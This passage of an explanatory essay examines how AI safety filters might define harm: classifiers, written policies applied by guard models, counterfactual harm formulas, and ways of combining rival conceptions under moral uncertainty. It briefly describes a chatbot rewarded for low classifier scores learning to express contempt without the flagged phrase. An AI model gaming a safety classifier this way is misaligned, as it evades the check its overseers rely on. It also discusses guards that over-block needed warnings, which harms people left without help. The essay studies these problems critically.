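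Even passing would have shown only that a classifier agrees with certain labels. The method treats the 10,000 texts as the definition of harmful behaviour, so it guarantees nothing about kinds of harm missing from them, such as violations of privacy. The guarantee also covers only the final layer, not the much larger part of the model that turns a text into numbers. The region can also be a poor description of harm. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23 per cent of the harmful texts the researchers had held back, although the classifier labelled 98.5 per cent of the test texts correctly. A developer could build a region from each group's labels, but a proof about that region would still depend on how well the examples represented the group's standard.

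### Optimisation, reasons and revision

The classifier that relies on "you people" might work reasonably well on ordinary comments, because the phrase often accompanies contempt. But if a developer rewards a chatbot for getting low scores from it, the chatbot can learn to express contempt without using the phrase. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a capable system is to be optimised for it. The failure is worse if the classifier is meant to define harm rather than just detect it, because contemptuous messages with low scores then count as harmless by definition.

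The way a developer uses the classifier can reduce the pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. A developer can meet this condition by requiring scores below a fixed threshold instead of rewarding ever lower scores. An ensemble of classifiers also helps because a message has to get past every one, but it helps less when the classifiers make the same mistakes.

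Classifiers do worse at giving reasons that people can inspect. A commenter who learns only that a post scored 0.9 has no reasoning to dispute. Readable rules like those Oesterling and colleagues inferred from labels would help if they matched the classifier closely enough. Classifiers can be revised, but the process is clumsy, because retraining one to correct its classification of the choir notice may also change how it classifies other texts.

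### Written policies applied by a model

A group could instead write down what it considers harmful and have a language model apply the document. People could then read the rules, dispute one clause and change it without collecting thousands of new labels. In October 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models for this purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the internal tool behind them lets OpenAI update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Small communities often have too few examples to train a good classifier, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, such models suit developers in that position as well as nuanced subjects.

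The models do not yet apply policies reliably. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger safeguard model correctly labelled a text under every policy it received in only 46.3 per cent of cases. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

For *SafePyramid*, a test with policies of about 20 rules each, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, gave these results:

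| Type of policy | Exactly right | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 97% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 95% |
| The same, with invented concepts | 12.9% | 90% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes 20 independent judgements per policy, but it shows that a model can judge most rules correctly and still rarely get a whole policy right. Newer models probably do better. The row with invented concepts is the most relevant to rival conceptions of harm because the models could not rely on familiar ideas of safety. A real community's standard would rarely be as unfamiliar as a fictional one, but its members may use ordinary words such as "respect" in unusual ways.

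A model may also give the right verdict without following the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard, a model built to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for a general-purpose model that reasoned before answering. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. Overlap between the deleted rule and the remaining ones might explain some of the unchanged verdicts, but the order of the rules should not affect the verdict. If a group wrote its own policy for such a model, the verdicts might still reflect the model's conception of harm rather than the group's.

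These models' explanations are useful only if the verdicts depend on them. OpenAI warns that its models' visible reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they're interpreting.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model achieved an F1 score of 73.1 per cent on the paper's own test, compared with 13.1 for LlamaGuard3, an earlier model. But the test contains few contested judgements of harm. Its rules cover matters such as discounts and returns, and the researchers tried to make every item unambiguous. In a check of 25 items, the human annotators agreed on all of them. A rule against contempt for gay people would be harder, because Ana and Ben could accept the wording and still disagree about whether the parade comment breaks it. Most benchmarks also use one fixed policy, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which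 instead tests image classifiers on policies with different categories of harm from those they learned.

### Causal definitions and their baselines

Philosophers usually explain harm by comparison, as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. In simplified form:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

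U is the affected person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The formula compares the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, averaging over the possibilities if that is uncertain. The "max" prevents cases in which the action made things better from cancelling out the harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

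This definition does well on several of the tests because it applies to any action, makes the reasons for a judgment explicit and does not depend on whether a text contains a particular phrase. But it requires a utility function, a default action and a causal model that predicts how people would have fared under each action, and nobody has an accurate causal model for a comment section. The table gives invented figures for a gay reader who sees the parade comment and stays on the site.

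| What lowers the reader's utility | Default action | Utility by default | Utility after the comment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slights or exclusion | Post nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Slights or exclusion | Complain about the road closures | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Slights or exclusion | Post a slur, as this commenter usually does | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Exclusion only | Post nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ana, who counts a slight as a harm, would accept the top row, and Ben, who counts only exclusion, would accept the bottom one. The formula lets them state their disagreement precisely but does not resolve it. Using the reader's own preferences would not settle whose utilities matter either. If a devout resident most wants the march not to take place, the formula would count the march as harming that resident.

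The choice of default can also depend on who owes what to whom. In one of the paper's examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is an acquaintance, the natural default is that she gives him nothing, so she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage, because statements about harm are ambiguous until someone specifies the comparison. That is a good reason to use the formula to analyse disputes about harm, though it does not settle them.

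An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a related definition. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default utility and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This definition and the formula can give different results for people who are well off. Suppose a thief steals half of a lottery winner's prize, reducing the winner's utility from 1 to 0.9. Under the formula, with no theft as the default, the harm is 0.1. Under the appendix's definition, the theft is harmless if the default utility is an ordinary person's, say 0.5, but harmful if it is a lottery winner's. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate with controversial borderline cases.

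### What avoiding a union of definitions guarantees

If no single definition of harm is satisfactory, a developer might adopt several and avoid any action that is harmful under at least one of them. Anyone who accepts one of these definitions can then accept that the remaining actions are safe. But the approach does not guarantee safety under other definitions. For example, definitions built from the judgements of LGBTQ+, devout and secular annotators would offer no protection against a harm that only disabled people would recognise.

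Each added definition can only reduce the number of permitted actions, and eventually none may remain. Publishing nothing is always permitted when the classifiers judge only published texts, so every action can be ruled out only if a definition also applies to what the moderator does. Suppose one conception counts publicly demeaning a group as a harm, and another counts silencing a speaker as one. The table gives invented figures for the amount of harm, under each conception, in three ways of handling the parade comment.

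| Moderator's action | Harm from demeaning a group | Harm from silencing a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the comment up | 3 | 0 |
| Remove it | 0 | 6 |
| Hide it behind a warning | 1 | 1.5 |

Each of the three actions is harmful under at least one conception, so the union forbids them all. Asking the commenter to reword doesn't help, because the moderator must show or hide the comment in the meantime. A chatbot can face the same problem when a carer asks what dose of a parent's sleeping pills is dangerous. The answer could help someone misuse the pills, but refusing could leave the parent at risk, and some people would count refusing help as a harm in itself.

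Moderators ordinarily avoid this conflict only by assuming that blocking is harmless. Amer and colleagues disagree, arguing that a cautious guard may block warnings and remedies that people need, or criticism that would have exposed a fault in the policy. If they are right, the drawbacks of a union include the harm done by blocking, as well as the inconvenience of false alarms.

### Weighing conceptions by how likely they are to be right

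The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose another approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person unsure which moral theory is correct can assign each theory a credence, or degree of belief. If the theories measure value on comparable scales, the person should choose the action with the highest expected value across them. The moderator would therefore choose the action with the least expected harm.

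Suppose the moderator has a credence of 0.6 in the view about demeaning a group and 0.4 in the view about silencing a speaker. Leaving the comment up has an expected harm of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and removing it has an expected harm of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Hiding it behind a warning has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, so it is the best choice, even though it does some harm on both views. A moderator who followed only the more credible view would remove the comment.

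The calculation assumes that 6 units of silencing are twice as bad as 3 units of demeaning, and it is unclear what could justify that comparison. If the theories only rank the actions, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a version of the Borda rule. Under each theory, an action earns a point for every action ranked below it and loses one for every action ranked above it. The moderator then weights each theory's points by their credence in that theory and adds them up. Removing the comment gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, hiding it behind a warning gets 0, and leaving it up gets −0.4. The recommendation changes from the warning to removal, although the credences and rankings have not changed.

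Calculating expected value requires the severity of each harm and the probability that each conception is correct, and classifiers provide neither. A score of 0.9 does not measure how severe a harm is. The share of annotators who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct, unless every annotator is equally likely to be right. Expected value can also give too much weight to an improbable theory under which something is enormously harmful. But unlike the union, it always produces a recommendation, and it can accept a minor harm under one conception to avoid a serious harm under another.

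### A cautious bound over plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a method that falls between the union and an average. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that is compatible with the evidence. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote could give the wrong answer if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. The committee is sure not to underestimate the risk of an action if it adopts the highest estimate any member gives.

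Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues take the highest estimate among the plausible ones. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total of probabilities, including its own. The table gives an invented example for one action.

| Theory | Probability | Running total | Share of the total | Estimated risk of harm |
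|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 95% | 0.16 | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 90% |

If α is 0.2, only theories 1 and 2 remain, and the cautious estimate is 5 per cent. If α is 0.1, theory 3 also remains, and the estimate is 30 per cent. Averaging the estimates of all four theories, weighted by probability, gives 11.5 per cent. The equivalent of the union rule, which takes the highest estimate from any theory, gives 90 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the developer would allow the action only if α were 0.2.

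Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is always at least as high as the true risk, provided α is smaller than δ multiplied by the true theory's prior probability (its probability before any evidence came in). If that prior probability was 25 per cent and the developer wants to be 95 per cent sure, α must be below 0.0125. All four theories then remain and the estimate rises to 90 per cent, so in this example a strong guarantee makes the method as cautious as the union.

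The same thing happened in a simulation where an agent chose among ten options and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. With α close to 0, the method prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

The proof also requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a probability above zero, much as a union protects only against harms that one of its definitions recognises. The method is also harder to apply to rival conceptions of harm because it works best when evidence gradually favours the true theory, which happens only if the theories predict different observations. When Ana and Ben expect the same effects from the parade comment and disagree only about whether a slight is a harm, no observation of those effects can favour either standard.

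Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one theory is about harm that occurs and another about harm that someone records. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence cannot change the theories' relative probability. Annotators' labels are records of what people call harmful. They can help answer the factual question of which standard a group applies, but not the question of which standard is right.

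### Changing standards and classifiers as evidence

Labels also go out of date. The concept of bullying, for example, has widened since the 1970s. If a classifier trained on labels from the 1970s had defined bullying, people who applied the word to a single vicious message would have been misusing it, and could not have argued that the older standard was too narrow. Defining harm by a classifier trained on today's labels would likewise rule out arguments that today's standards are too narrow or too broad.

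Retraining a classifier to keep it up to date usually relies on a standard of harm outside the classifier. Developers usually retrain because the old verdicts no longer match what people judge to be harmful, or because critics have shown those verdicts to be unjustified. If the classifier defined harm, its old verdicts could not be wrong, and the new labels would only change what "harm" means.

Classifiers are therefore best used as evidence of what a group would object to. If a group's classifier rightly flags 64 comments and wrongly flags 46, as in the earlier arithmetic, there is a 58 per cent chance that the group would object to a flagged comment. That is enough reason to ask some of its members about the comment, but not enough to conclude that they object. Classifiers trained on different groups can also help find comments on which standards may differ, much as Dalrymple and colleagues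 suggest searching for cases that distinguish two specifications. People's answers about those comments could then improve the labels or a written policy.

One objection is that moderators cannot consult anyone about millions of comments a day, so the classifier will decide most cases whether or not people call it a definition. Automatic decisions also treat everyone the same and prevent moderators from making exceptions for friends. A speed limit has similar advantages, but it defines speeding rather than dangerous driving, and a council can lower it after an accident. A classifier's threshold can work in the same way if people can appeal by arguing that the comment was harmless, and sometimes win.

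An appeal needs someone with the power to grant it. Amer and colleagues say that the people responsible must have the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise the policy or suspend the system, and that a human approval step is not enough. For the choir notice, this means having a moderator who can publish it and have the classifier corrected.
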